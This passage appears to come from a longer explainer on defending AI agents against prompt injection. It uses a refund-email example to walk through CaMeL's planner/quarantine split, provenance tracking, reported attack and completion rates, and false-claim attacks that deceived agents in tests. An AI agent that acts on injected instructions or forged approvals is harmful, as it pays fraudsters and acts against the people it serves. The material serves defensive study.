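An attacker who could change both the database and the source code could still make them agree, though changing the code usually means getting past human review.

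### How CaMeL would handle the refund email

All these defenses rely on a model to make the right decision after it has read the attacker's text. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed, takes some of those decisions away from the model. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), it builds on Willison's idea of splitting an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted material. *ToolFence* (2026) describes how the parts work together. In the refund case, they would do the following:

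1. The planning model reads the clerk's request, but not the inbox. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, extracts each refund request and pays the approved ones.
2. A restricted interpreter runs the program and calls the email tool.
3. A quarantined model reads the emails. It can't choose the program's next step, and only fills in values such as the amount, the account number and whether the email reports an approval.
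4. The interpreter attaches a record of provenance to each value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the provenance of the values in the call and allows or blocks it.

The provenance carries over to anything the program computes. If f combines two values x and y, then

sources(f(x, y)) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

so an amount that the program converts into another currency still counts as coming from the stranger's email.

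This design gives a stronger guarantee than training does. The email can't make the agent forward the inbox, because the program had no such step when the email arrived. The planning model never reads a forged system message or imitation reasoning, so neither can affect it. The quarantined model may still treat the forgery as genuine, but the most it can do is return a wrong value.

CaMeL's success supports the view that many injections work by reaching the part of the agent that chooses actions, but it doesn't show that CaMeL's models understand who is speaking.

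Splitting the agent is not enough by itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with and without the policy checks. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With them off, some injections succeeded. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so the file's author could again control what the agent did.

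### What the protection costs

Papers differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss "comparatively modest". In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. They say that CaMeL by default rejects any tool call that contains untrusted data, and they blame many of the failures on treating all such data as equally risky.

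*AgentSys* (2026) reports a severe loss of usefulness with CaMeL, which used 6.09 million tokens on AgentDojo, compared with 3.25 million for the defense the paper proposes. *ToolFence* attributes CaMeL's slowness to the number of steps, since it may have to write a program, correct its errors and call the quarantined model several times for one task.

These disagreements partly reflect the choice of model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another system-level defense, DRIFT, with five models each. In most combinations of defense and model, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. When there was no attack, the agents completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of tasks, depending on the combination. A company would have to measure a defense's effect on task completion with its own model, tasks and policies.

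Borrowing only part of CaMeL's design may not preserve its protection. Nguyen and colleagues added a CaMeL-style gate to their command-line agents, with rules drawn only from the user's request, but it barely changed the attack success rate. They caution that this result applies to their adaptation, not to CaMeL in general.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a different design that keeps the ordinary agent loop and enforces permissions outside the model. The test inserted the malicious tool call directly, as if an injection had already fooled the model. In 14 of the roughly 18 cases that remained a problem, the attack used the same type of action as the user's task. A permission to make payments has the same weakness, because it covers payments to fraudsters as well as employees.

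### False claims that pass the checks

Suppose the company makes CaMeL more useful by relaxing its strict rule. The program now takes each employee's account number from the payroll system, and the policy accepts refund amounts from emails, up to a limit. An outsider who poses as an employee gains nothing, because the money goes to the employee's real account. But a dishonest employee can still claim a refund that nobody approved.

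| Value | Where it came from | How the program uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | Payroll system | Part of the payment |
| Amount | Employee's email | Part of the payment, up to the limit |
| Approved: yes | Employee's email | Decides whether to make the payment |

The false approval only determines whether the program reaches the payment step, so a policy that checks the values in the payment allows it. The company could use stricter tracking, which adds the source of a condition to every action that depends on it. The payment would then count as depending on the email, and the policy could block it. However, the policy would also block payments with genuine approvals.

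*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a similar limit. A user asks the agent to make a payment that a document specifies, but an attacker has changed the document. The user has let the document decide, so its data is supposed to affect the payment. CaMeL's designers exclude this case from the attacks they aim to stop. Four separate systems failed on the same kind of case, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the approach and not in any one system.

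In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested false claims that contain no instruction. A user asks a coding agent to add a software package, and the agent finds two candidates. The publisher of one falsely claims in its catalog entry that the other is no longer in development. The publisher wrote the entry under its real name, so the provenance is correct. A policy that required the package name to come from the user would make the task impossible, since the user never named one, while a policy that accepts names from the catalog would also accept the dishonest publisher's package.

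In the main test, the agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 cases. Louck and colleagues then rewrote every description as a statement by its publisher, so the agent could see that the criticism came from a competitor. The agent still chose the same package in all 72 cases, and relied on the claim even while stating who had made it. This is direct evidence that knowing the speaker isn't always enough to protect an agent. Results varied by model. Across 13 other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to nearly 100%.

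Louck and colleagues propose checking a publisher's *standing*, meaning whether its identity entitles it to make a claim about a given subject. A publisher may describe its own package, but it has no standing to say that someone else's package is dead. Software can check standing by looking up who owns each package, without determining whether the claim is true. When Louck and colleagues used the check to decide which entries needed attention, it stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest selections. The check doesn't stop publishers from lying about their own products.

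In the refund example, an employee has standing to say what the trip cost but not what the department head decided. Honest employees also report approvals by email, so a standing check would flag real approvals as well as fake ones.

### The problem of true approvals

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise this objection to isolating an agent from outside content, as CaMeL does. They argue that it is impossible for the agent to avoid both errors unless it has different evidence for real and false approvals.

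CaMeL could get that evidence from an approvals database that only department heads can edit. If the planning model's program looked up the approval there, the approval would have a trusted source, and the policy could allow the payment. The agent could still use the email to find the right approval. This works only if the company keeps such records, and a refund that the head approved in conversation would still need another check.

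The agent could also ask a person. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk:

- read-only actions go ahead after a basic check of provenance;
- changes within the user's own files need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data;
- irreversible or external actions, including payments, need full checks and stronger approval.

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general version. The system divides its trust in the agent's information and plan by the risk of the action. It acts when the ratio is high, checks with the user when it is intermediate, and refuses when it is low. They haven't tested the rule, and they don't settle how to put a number on trust in an email, which is difficult.

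Confirmation helps only if the person knows something the agent doesn't. If the clerk sees only "approved refund, pay now?", they have no more evidence than the agent had. The request should mark the approval as unconfirmed and name the department head who could confirm it. Tallam and Miller also warn that people who see too many confirmation requests start to accept them without reading. *Bounded Agents* measured how many tasks its agent could complete with human approval, but it simulated the human, so its result can't show whether a real clerk would notice a fraudulent refund.
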